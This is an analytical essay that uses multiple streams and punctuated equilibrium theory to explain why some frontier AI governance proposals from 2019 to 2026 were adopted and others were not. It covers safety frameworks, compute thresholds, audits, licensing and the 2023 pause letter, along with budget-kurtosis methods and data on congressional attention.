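# Explaining the success and failure of AI governance ideas with policy-process theory

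## Which AI governance ideas were adopted and which were not, 2019 to 2026

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2019, think tanks, universities, nonprofits and AI companies have published many proposals for it. Most of the best-known ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and companies adopted some of these proposals within a year or two and did not adopt others. Knowing who made a proposal or what danger it addressed does little to help predict whether it was adopted.

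"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper of July 2023, had 24 authors from think tanks, universities, technology companies and a law firm. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists its recommendations, which include reports of AI incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and, for the riskiest models, a government licence. By December 2026 California law required incident reports and protected whistleblowers, and Illinois had enacted an annual audit requirement. Licensing made no progress in the United States, and President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI disclaims any mandatory licensing or permitting regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). These recommendations had the same authors, date and target problem, so something else must explain why only some were adopted.

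### Policy-process theory

Policy-process theory is the branch of political science that studies how problems and proposals get government attention and become, or fail to become, policy. Textbooks often draw the process as a cycle in which a government notices a problem, compares solutions, picks one and carries it out. In *Policy concepts in 1000 words*, Cairney (2021) argues that the cycle describes actual policymaking poorly, although many governments use it to describe their own work. Cairney focuses instead on policymakers with limited attention and what surrounds them, which includes the other people and organisations involved, the rules they follow, their relationships, the beliefs that dominate discussion, and outside events. Theories of the policy process differ mainly in how they connect these parts.

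The standard handbook, *Theories of the Policy Process*, covers the three theories that matter here:

- Multiple streams theory, which John Kingdon published in 1984, holds that a proposal becomes policy when someone joins it to a recognised problem and a favourable political situation during a short policy window.
- Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993, holds that policy stays stable for long periods while a small group controls how people understand an issue and who decides on it, then changes abruptly when that control breaks.
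- The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier developed from the late 1980s, holds that people with shared core beliefs work together across organisations for years to turn those beliefs into policy.

Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, points out that many issues reach a government's agenda and never lead to a measure. AI licensing is an example. In 2023 OpenAI, one of the companies that would have needed a licence, publicly asked for licensing, but no licensing measure followed.

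### What counts as an idea, and as adoption

An idea here means a mechanism, such as an annual audit, rather than a particular bill. Bills bundle mechanisms together, so counting bills gives misleading results. California's SB 1047 contained safety protocols, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, a shutdown requirement, civil liability and checks on the customers of cloud companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes as a pared-down version of the same bill. Counting these bills as one failure and one success would miss that safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection survived, while the liability and cloud provisions did not.

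Signé counts a policy as adopted when a government formally selects it from competing alternatives. That is too narrow for AI, where many ideas exist for years as company practice before any legislature acts. Adoption here therefore has three levels:

- Not taken up: no government requires the idea or runs it as a programme, and the leading developers do not practise it.
- Voluntary practice: several leading developers follow the idea, or a government offers it, and nobody has a legal duty to take part.
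- Binding rule: a law or regulation requires it. A law that has passed but has not yet taken effect counts, with its start date.

A note marks any reversal. The scale covers the United States (federal and state), the European Union and Britain. Including China would change some of the results, since providers of public generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator since August 2023.

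The hard part of the coding is deciding whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted, because legislatures seldom pass a proposal as written. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to hire an outside evaluator. Under the final text, developers need only disclose whether they used one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS. A generous coder could count that as an adopted audit and could find some trace of almost any failed proposal in a later law, while a strict coder would find hardly any successes.

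An idea counts as surviving if the measure keeps the feature named in the idea's one-line definition, even if it loses scope, penalties or detail. For an audit, that feature is the duty to allow an independent check, which the Illinois law includes and SB 53 does not. Each idea gets the highest level it has reached in any jurisdiction covered. This is lenient, because an audit mandate in one American state ranks alongside export controls that apply nationwide.

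### Twelve ideas and their outcomes

The ideas in the table below are hand-picked and include failures so that they can be compared with the successes. The oldest is export controls on chips, which Saif Khan, an analyst at CSET, argued for in December 2019 as a way to protect the American and allied lead in AI chips. Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended work on third-party audits in April 2020, and Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments in August 2021 to build their own capacity to measure AI systems. The other nine ideas gained prominence in 2023 or 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. The people and organisations listed are early proponents, though not always the first.

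Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Idea | Definition | Early proponent and date | Outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | A developer's published policy tying safeguards to tested levels of dangerous capability | ARC Evals (now METR), an evaluation nonprofit, and Anthropic, September 2023 | Binding rule in three US states, after a voluntary start |
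| Government AI safety institutes | A state body with technical staff who evaluate frontier models | Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Voluntary practice; Britain and the US have both renamed theirs |
| Compute thresholds | A legal trigger set by the amount of training compute | Biden administration, October 2023 | Binding rule in the EU and three US states; reversed at federal level in January 2025 |
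| Chip export controls | Limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to rival states | Khan, December 2019 | Binding rule since October 2022; partly relaxed from 2025 |
| Incident reporting with whistleblower protection | A duty to report serious incidents to government, with protection for employees who raise concerns | "Frontier AI Regulation", July 2023 | Binding rule in California; enacted in Illinois |
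| Government testing before release | Government evaluation of a frontier model before the public can use it | UK government, November 2023 | Voluntary practice in the US and Britain |
| Mandatory third-party audits | A duty to let an independent auditor check a developer's compliance | Brundage and colleagues, April 2020 (audits in general) | Binding rule in Illinois, from January 2028 |
| Developer liability | A statute for frontier models that makes developers pay for catastrophic harm | State senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, February 2024 | Not taken up |
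| Licensing of frontier developers | Government permission as a condition of building or releasing a frontier model | Sam Altman of OpenAI, May 2023 | Not taken up |
| A six-month pause | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Not taken up |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | A duty on cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model | Microsoft, May 2023 | Not taken up |
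| A new international agency | An international body with power to inspect frontier developers | OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | Not taken up |

Most of the binding rules in the US come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), and all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring the other two. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's compute threshold for its heaviest obligations is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

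The laws differ more on how quickly developers must report incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York adopted only the incident-reporting half of the idea in the table, because its legislators removed whistleblower protection from the bill before it became law.

Audits are the weakest of the binding entries. New York and California both considered requiring them but dropped the requirement. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but these provisions do not take effect before 2028. Voluntary audits may arrive sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6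 December that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

The two ideas at the voluntary level are closely linked, since the institutes do much of the testing. They rank as voluntary because the scale measures what developers must do, and neither Britain nor the United States requires a developer to hand over a model. Neither institute still has "safety" in its name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises doubts about their independence.

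By June 2026 the American institute had voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. That month's executive order added a voluntary framework for federal vetting of models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Voluntary arrangements like these can change without a vote. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute early access to new models, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

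Of the ideas that were not adopted, liability came closest, since SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature before the governor vetoed it. After the veto, several state bills shifted from liability toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The liability row in the table refers to a special statute for frontier models. People can still sue AI companies under ordinary negligence and product-liability law.

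Know-your-customer rules are the least certain entry. The US Commerce Department proposed a federal version in January 2024 but has apparently never issued a final one, and the CSIS comparison shows that the three state laws place no duties on cloud companies. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025, but neither has the power to inspect a company, so under the coding rule the international agency counts as not adopted. The pause is the easiest to classify as not adopted, because the leading developers kept training more powerful models.

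The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists pauses, licensing regimes, new international institutions and safety practices inside AI companies as proposals for new policy. Of these, only the company practices have made any progress toward adoption.

### Five candidate explanations

CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits most of the table, but it doesn't separate two explanations. A law that copies what companies already do may pass because it costs them little, or because it is easy to draft and defend when someone has already tried it. The CSIS sample also includes only one outright failure, SB 1047. It omits the pause, which never became a bill, and the chip controls, which were neither modest nor copied from industry.

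Five explanations are worth separating, and each makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

- If cost to incumbents decides, ideas that cost the leading developers and large technology firms little should succeed, and ideas that could delay their products or expose them to large damages should fail.
- If the chance to adopt an idea voluntarily decides, ideas that one company can try without waiting for its rivals or the state should become practice first and law later.
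- If an institutional host decides, ideas that an existing body has the authority, staff and willingness to carry out should move quickly, and ideas that need a new organisation should stall.
- If measurability decides, ideas where compliance shows up as a number, a document or a shipment should do better than ideas that need a judgement about whether a model is safe enough.
- If timing decides, the same proposal should fail in one year and succeed in another with little change to its content.

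## Multiple streams theory and the policy window of 2023

The idea that a proposal's fate depends on timing goes back to Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. Kingdon borrowed from the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), in which people in organisations arrive with favourite solutions and attach them to whatever problem is under discussion. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) sums up Kingdon's view of policymaking as solutions looking for suitable problems.

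The theory assumes that policymakers have little time for any one issue and often don't know which policy they want until late in the process, and that participants come and go. It also assumes that most issues are ambiguous, meaning that people can reasonably think about the same facts in several ways. Frontier AI is a product-safety issue, a labour issue, a weapons issue and a contest with China, and more data about the models wouldn't settle which of these matters most. Ambiguity leaves room for persuasion by policy entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that invest time and reputation in getting a proposal adopted.

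### How the theory works

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams of activity that run side by side.

The problem stream contains conditions that might call for government action. A condition becomes a problem only when somebody persuades officials to treat it as one. That person can point to an indicator that is getting worse, the failures of an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem). Later authors use the term "problem broker" for someone who does this, with or without a solution to offer. Focusing events don't open policy windows automatically. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found that much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and organised groups are ready to act.

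In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and companies discuss, combine and revise proposals. Kingdon called this slow process of revising an idea and getting people used to it "softening up". The proposals that survive tend to meet five criteria:

- Officials can see how to carry the proposal out (technical feasibility).
- It fits the values of the specialists in the field.
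- Its cost is tolerable.
- The public is likely to accept it.
- Enough politicians are likely to support it.

The politics stream covers elections, party control, interest groups and the "national mood", which is what politicians believe the public thinks.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or when politics change, for example after an election. A good new proposal can't open one by itself. While the window is open, policy entrepreneurs join problems, proposals and politics together, which Kingdon's followers call coupling. Coupling can start from the problem, when officials need an answer to a crisis, or from the solution, when a new government looks for a reason to enact something it already favours.

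Kingdon's book explained how proposals reach the agenda, and later authors added a second step to explain decisions. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur gets a proposal considered. In the decision window, a politician in a leadership position has to assemble a majority for it through package deals and concessions. Formal rules such as vetoes matter much more in this second window. California's SB 1047 got through its agenda window and most of its decision window before the governor vetoed it.

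These authors also derived falsifiable hypotheses. One is that a proposal is much less likely to reach the agenda if it fails the survival criteria. Another is that problem brokers are more likely to succeed the more an indicator worsens, the more harm a focusing event does, or the more clearly an existing programme fails.

### Washington before ChatGPT

Knowing what federal officials were already considering helps in judging what changed in 2023. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 AI policy documents, about 2,300 pages in all, that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI.gov website. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions, events and frames. "Traditional" codes concerned economic growth, security and international competition, while "transformative" codes concerned social and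 ethical aims. Schiff coded some problems and solutions that fell in between as "hybrid".

An ethical frame appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, usually in the introduction or mission statement. Innovation appeared in only slightly more, 59, but it was the leading frame in 40 documents, compared with 12 for ethics. Nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes, which were prominent in the press, hardly appeared. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

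Schiff offers two of Kingdon's criteria, technical feasibility and fit with policymakers' values, as possible explanations. Officials could picture technical fixes for a problem like privacy, but the Commerce Department and its standards agency wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to build ethical considerations into AI standards. Calls to reduce inequality, or to regulate strictly as a precaution, may have gone beyond what policymakers would accept. Schiff also suggests that individual agencies narrowed broad ethical aims to fit their usual work.

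One person did all the coding, and the documents come mainly from the executive branch. Schiff inferred the explanations from the same documents they are meant to explain, so the study can't confirm them. Its list of solutions is still useful for understanding 2023. The 16 categories include standards, risk assessment, and monitoring and reporting, all of which later appeared in federal or state measures. None of the categories is a licence or a halt to development, although Schiff may have left out rare proposals.

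Congress showed less interest than the agencies. Representative Jerry McNerney, who took over the AI caucus in 2018, said a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the House's 435 members, according to a June 2023 article in Gulf News.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process*, treat the release and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event. Focusing events in the research literature are typically harmful, like an oil spill or an earthquake, while ChatGPT was a popular product. It showed millions of people what language models could do, but problem brokers still had to explain what was dangerous about them.

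The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, was the most prominent early attempt. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023).

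Official attention followed within weeks, as a timeline in The Republic of Agora (2024) shows. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet visited the White House. On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified in the Senate, where Altman asked for licensing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and several heads of AI companies signed it. On 21 June Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented a framework for AI legislation.

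According to Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023), Schumer spent the summer and autumn of 2023 on private briefings and "insight forums" for senators and planned to start pushing for legislation in January 2024. Congress did not pass a comprehensive law afterward.

After several leading companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The administration based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over private industry. Using an existing statute removed the usual obstacle in the decision window, because Biden did not need a majority in Congress. It also meant that the next president could cancel the order alone,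 which Trump did in January 2025.

British policy changed over the same months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had welcomed AI. Verdict (2023) reported that by June, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, he wanted Britain to lead on regulating it. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the shift to a sense of crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. On 1 and 2 November, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, and leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The United States announced its own institute in the same week.

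### Which proposals were ready

If the theory is right, the proposals that succeeded in 2023 should be ones that specialists had worked out before the window opened. The table compares five of the twelve ideas.

| Idea | Preparation before 2023 | What its supporters joined it to | Result by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI safety institutes | A worked-out case for government capacity to measure AI systems, from 2021 | Worry that only the companies could test their models; Sunak's wish for British leadership | Britain and the US both announced one |
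| Compute thresholds | No long public campaign | Worry about more dangerous future models; a White House that could act without Congress | Binding, through the executive order |
| Mandatory third-party audits | Recommendations from 2020 onward | No national leader made them a priority | No mandate |
| Licensing | No existing body to issue AI licences | Altman's warnings to the Senate | No measure |
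| A six-month pause | None in this form | Fear of losing control of AI | No bill |

The institutes fit the theory well. The idea was two years old, it cost little, and both governments could create an institute without new legislation. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) considers them the main success of the period and argues that founding an institution provokes little resistance, because most objections concern the specific powers it gets later.

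Audits and compute thresholds fit the theory less well. Audits had the longest preparation of the five ideas, but no government required them in 2023. Compute thresholds had little public history but became binding within a year of ChatGPT's release. Preparation was therefore not sufficient for adoption, and it was not strictly necessary when a president could act alone. Chip export controls fall outside this window because they predate ChatGPT.

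### Why the pause did not reach a decision

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, regarded the letter as a success and cited the Senate hearings and the British summit as signs of a political awakening. This is a reasonable judgement about the letter's effect on the agenda, although ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led to hearings anyway. The letter's organisers did well as problem brokers but badly as policy entrepreneurs, because officials accepted that there was a problem and then joined it to other people's solutions.

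Feasibility was an obvious weakness. As Fortune noted, the letter demanded a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it. No government then had an office that could check what a lab was training. The pause also had to include every key developer, so a single refusal could have undone it.

The proposed pause also fit poorly with official values. The most common "problem" in the documents that Schiff coded was the need to realise AI's benefits, which a pause would have deliberately delayed. Leicht argues that rules aimed at future dangers impose costs immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see. A pause would have imposed those costs on a handful of competing companies.

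Finally, no leading politician in Washington or London championed the pause, so no legislature had to vote on it. One case can't show which of these weaknesses mattered most, but a comparison with licensing helps a little, because even a leading company's support was not enough to get that demanding proposal through Congress.

### Acting without a finished solution

The early success of the compute threshold suggests that softening up matters less when a technology is new. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) develop a version of this argument in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*. Kingdon assumed that policymakers face too much information and too many possible solutions. With a new technology, there may be too little evidence to tell whether any proposal would work, so specialists can't produce a finished one. If public concern is high, policymakers may act anyway, using what Hemesath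 and Wenzelburger call an "ad-hoc solution", a provisional measure that rests on a rule of thumb or copies a policy from another field. The two expect precautionary measures to be especially common and cite Europe's moratorium on genetically modified organisms.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger would therefore amend the hypothesis about the survival criteria. A proposal that fails the criteria would still be unlikely to reach the agenda, unless it offers an ad-hoc solution under this kind of uncertainty. Their article is theoretical, with no systematic test and no examples from AI.

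The events of 2023 support about half of the argument. The compute threshold looks like an ad-hoc solution. Nobody could reliably measure how dangerous a future model would be, so officials used the amount of computation as a stand-in. But the pause was the most precautionary proposal available, and no government adopted it. Hemesath and Wenzelburger could reply that much depends on what trusted experts recommend, and in 2023 the experts disagreed. Some signed the pause letter, while the heads of the leading labs warned of extinction and kept training new models. The reply is plausible, but the amended theory is hard to refute because it allows both well-prepared and unprepared proposals to succeed.

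### One industry in every stream

Multiple streams theory assumes that the streams are independent, so that developments in one do not affect the others. Altman's activities in May 2023 make this hard to accept. That month, he warned senators about the dangers of AI (problem stream), proposed licensing (policy stream), and held private meetings and a dinner with lawmakers (politics stream).

Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies do this systematically. According to a poster summarising their work, the companies influence what people regard as a problem by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and running the platforms that carry the news. Because they own the digital infrastructure, the solutions they offer look feasible and cheap to carry out. They also lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. Khanal and colleagues conclude that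 all this compromises the independence of the streams.

*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) argues that a "super policy entrepreneur" can influence how windows emerge, while an ordinary policy entrepreneur waits for one. It has this influence because it works in every stream, at every stage from agenda-setting to evaluation, and across many policy areas at once. The term describes an ideal type that real companies only approximate, and the paper acknowledges that institutions and politics limit their influence. In a feature published by the National University of Singapore, Taeihagh says the team had expected more clashes between technology companies and governments but found a growing "symbiosis", although public opposition can still block the companies.

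The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, has tried to count cases of such influence. Its paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* covers 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fit a pattern of regulatory capture, meaning that industry bends regulation to its own interests. The narrative that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common patterns. Lobbyists are most active around events like these, so the count is weak evidence of how much influence companies have the rest of the time.

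None of this work measures how often companies get their way, and the twelve ideas suggest that they often don't. Three of the five failures had early proponents in the industry: licensing, know-your-customer rules for cloud providers and an international agency. The companies were active in every stream and still failed to get these proposals adopted. They may be better at blocking proposals than at passing them, since an opponent needs to stop a proposal at only one step of the process. They may also not have pushed hard for measures that would have constrained them.

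Herweg and colleagues defend the assumption of independence as a conceptual device. They write that researchers need only treat the streams as independent, even if they are not so in every case. This keeps the theory useful for organising a case, but it gives up a claim that evidence could test. The narrower claim that audits and government measurement of AI existed as proposed solutions before the window opened holds up better for 2023. Many of the same people and companies were active in all three streams, but researchers had proposed both ideas well before ChatGPT made either seem urgent.

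### Whether anyone can identify a window in advance

If researchers call a period a policy window only because policy changed in it, the claim that policy changes during windows is true by definition. Critics have long complained more broadly that the concepts of multiple streams theory are loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory and only 334 that applied it. They also quote an earlier review, which found that researchers use the theory's terms without sharing definitions of them.

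One remedy is to measure the streams before the outcome is known. Signé describes indicators that Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis proposed in 2016, including sudden changes in social statistics, the budgetary cost of a proposal and the strength of organised opposition. Signé also summarises a later study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI led congressional attention only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, not when they discussed ethics. Measurements like these could show in advance which versions of a problem are likely to attract policymakers' attention.

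Some people recognised the window of 2023 at the time. According to Leicht, policy organisations saw it opening after ChatGPT's release and worked hard to use it. By June any reporter could see the full briefing rooms in Congress. One forecast about the decision window, which required only the congressional calendar, also proved correct. In mid-2023 the International Bar Association's *US and EU policymakers move to regulate after industry rings alarm bells* reported that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, expected no comprehensive framework from Congress that year and warned that the next year would run into presidential election politics.

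The size of the window was harder to judge. Leicht concluded in December 2024 that it had been too small for the ambitions of AI safety advocates, but by then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Biden's order was in danger. Within two years, three states had frontier AI laws. The theory has no rule for when one window ends and another begins, so researchers could assign these laws to the 2023 window or to a later one.

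### How the theory relates to the five explanations

Several of the five candidate explanations restate parts of Kingdon's theory. An idea is easier to call technically feasible if companies have already tried it, an existing institution can carry it out, or officials can measure compliance. Timing is the policy window. Cost to incumbents overlaps only partly, because Kingdon's cost criterion is mainly about public budgets, while companies' objections belong to the politics stream as interest-group opposition.

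Multiple streams theory is compatible with all five explanations, so evidence for any of them is not evidence against the theory. Because the theory does not rank the criteria, it cannot predict whether a cheap but unmeasurable proposal will do better than an expensive but measurable one. The five explanations make different predictions in such cases, so they are easier to test.

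## Punctuated equilibrium theory and the 2025 turn toward competitiveness

Multiple streams theory concentrates on the moments when policy changes, while punctuated equilibrium theory also tries to explain the much longer periods when it doesn't. Baumgartner and Jones took the name from evolutionary biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued in 1972 that species stay nearly the same for long periods and then change quickly. AI policy seemed to go through this kind of rapid change in early 2025. Within about four weeks, the United States revoked its main executive order on AI, the European Commission gave up on a proposed liability law, and the American and British governments refused to sign an international declaration on AI.

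### How the theory works

Like multiple streams theory, punctuated equilibrium theory starts from policymakers' limited attention. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that governments cope by leaving most issues to policy subsystems, which are groups of officials, companies, advocates and experts who regularly deal with one policy area. Many subsystems work in parallel, and each changes policy a little at a time through bargaining. Congress and the president take up a few prominent issues, one after another, and large changes tend to happen when they do.

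Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs an institution in charge of the issue and a favourable policy image (the prevailing public understanding of the issue). American nuclear power is their best-known example. A small group of specialists ran it with little interference as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

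Most of the time a subsystem works by negative feedback, in which pressure for change meets resistance and policy returns to about where it was. Under positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. American crime policy went through a period of positive feedback in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then diverged, and the issue returned to its subsystem. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three was the main cause.

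People who want change can also try venue shopping, which means looking for a more favorable institution with authority to decide the issue. The United States has many venues, including committees with overlapping responsibilities, courts and fifty states, so a group that loses in one can try another. Its opponents can do the same. After immigrant-rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

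In later work, Jones and others put more weight on institutional friction, the difficulty that rules and limited attention add to any decision. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) illustrates it with Social Security, the American public pension. Throughout the 1940s, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged Congress to expand the programme and members introduced many bills, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments. In 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and greatly expanded coverage. Spending grew by 25% in the next fiscal year and 37% in the one after. The change was very large when it came because friction had blocked every moderate adjustment.

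### Measuring punctuation

Researchers test the theory by collecting many percentage changes, such as the yearly change in each part of a budget, and looking at the shape of their distribution. The usual measure is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

Here x is each percentage change, μ is the average change and n is the number of changes. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives extreme values a very large weight. A normal (bell-shaped) curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is.

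Suppose a budget stays flat for 19 years and then jumps by 20%. The average change is 1%, so 19 of the deviations are −1 and one is 19. The variance is (19 × 1 + 361) / 20 = 19, and the fourth moment is (19 × 1 + 130,321) / 20 = 6,517. Kurtosis is 6,517 / 19², or about 18. If a budget instead rises by 5% and falls by 3% in alternate years, its average change is also 1%, but every deviation is 4 points above or below it. The variance is 16, the fourth moment is 256, and kurtosis is 256 / 16² = 1. The two budgets have similar variances, so you could not tell from variance alone that only the first was punctuated.

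In a large set of changes, high kurtosis usually appears as a tall peak with fat tails. The peak consists of the many years in which almost nothing happened, and the tails consist of extreme changes, which are much more common than in a normal distribution, while moderate changes are scarce. If a government responded in proportion to thousands of unrelated developments in society, the changes should roughly follow a normal curve, with many moderate changes. A tall peak with fat tails therefore suggests that the government ignored most developments and then overreacted to a few.

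The table gives some published values for the United States. The last two columns come from *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009), which also covers Belgium and Denmark. L-kurtosis is a related measure that depends less on single extreme values.

| Series | Kurtosis, 2003 study | Kurtosis, 2009 study | L-kurtosis, 2009 study |
|---|---|---|---|
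| Normal curve, for comparison | 3 | 3 | 0.12 |
| House of Representatives elections | 3.67 | 7.17 | 0.30 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority | 85.29 | 66.47 | 0.48 |

Every series is more punctuated than a normal curve, and budgets are by far the most punctuated. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same general pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential.

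The evidence that friction causes these differences is weaker. If it does, kurtosis should rise steadily from elections and news coverage, where change is easy, through hearings and laws to budgets. The 2003 values fit this only roughly, since House hearings score higher than statutes. In the L-kurtosis figures, the American series on elections and news average about 0.26, as do those on bills, hearings, orders and laws, and only the budgets stand out. The choice of measure matters, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about which to use.

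These methods can't show whether AI policy has been punctuated. There are only about ten years of data, and the 2009 study warns that its approach may not work for a single policy area, where one outside shock can dominate the results. For AI, the theory has to be tested with simpler counts and the order of events.

### Attention to AI before and after ChatGPT

American legislatures are paying much more attention to AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry's share of the witnesses nearly tripled to 37%, the largest of any group, while academia's fell to 15%. The states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), counted 49 state laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, so the fastest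 growth came soon after ChatGPT's release.

Many of these laws are narrow, and their number is a poor measure of their importance. The counts do show that interest in AI did not fade in 2025. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that congressional committees held four hearings on AI in a single week that September. Since politicians were still paying attention, the change in 2025 must have been in how they understood the issue.

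It is hard to measure whether the public influences that understanding. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tried to do so using about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics, and competition (AI as a geopolitical contest). Schiff then tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

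When public posting about AI in general rose by one standard deviation, posts from Congress rose by 22% over their weekly average (p = 0.003). The increase was 20% for innovation (p = 0.015), while the smaller increases for ethics (13%, p = 0.149) and competition (4%, p = 0.733) were not statistically significant. The effect of posts from Congress on public posting was only about 2%. A second model, which tested whether public posts predicted posts from Congress over the following weeks, gave similar results.

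The result for ethics is uncertain because members of Congress posted about AI ethics only about twice a week, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of 13%. People who use the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of the public, and many probably work in technology. Schiff cautions against interpreting the results as causal, because outside events could have influenced both groups at once.

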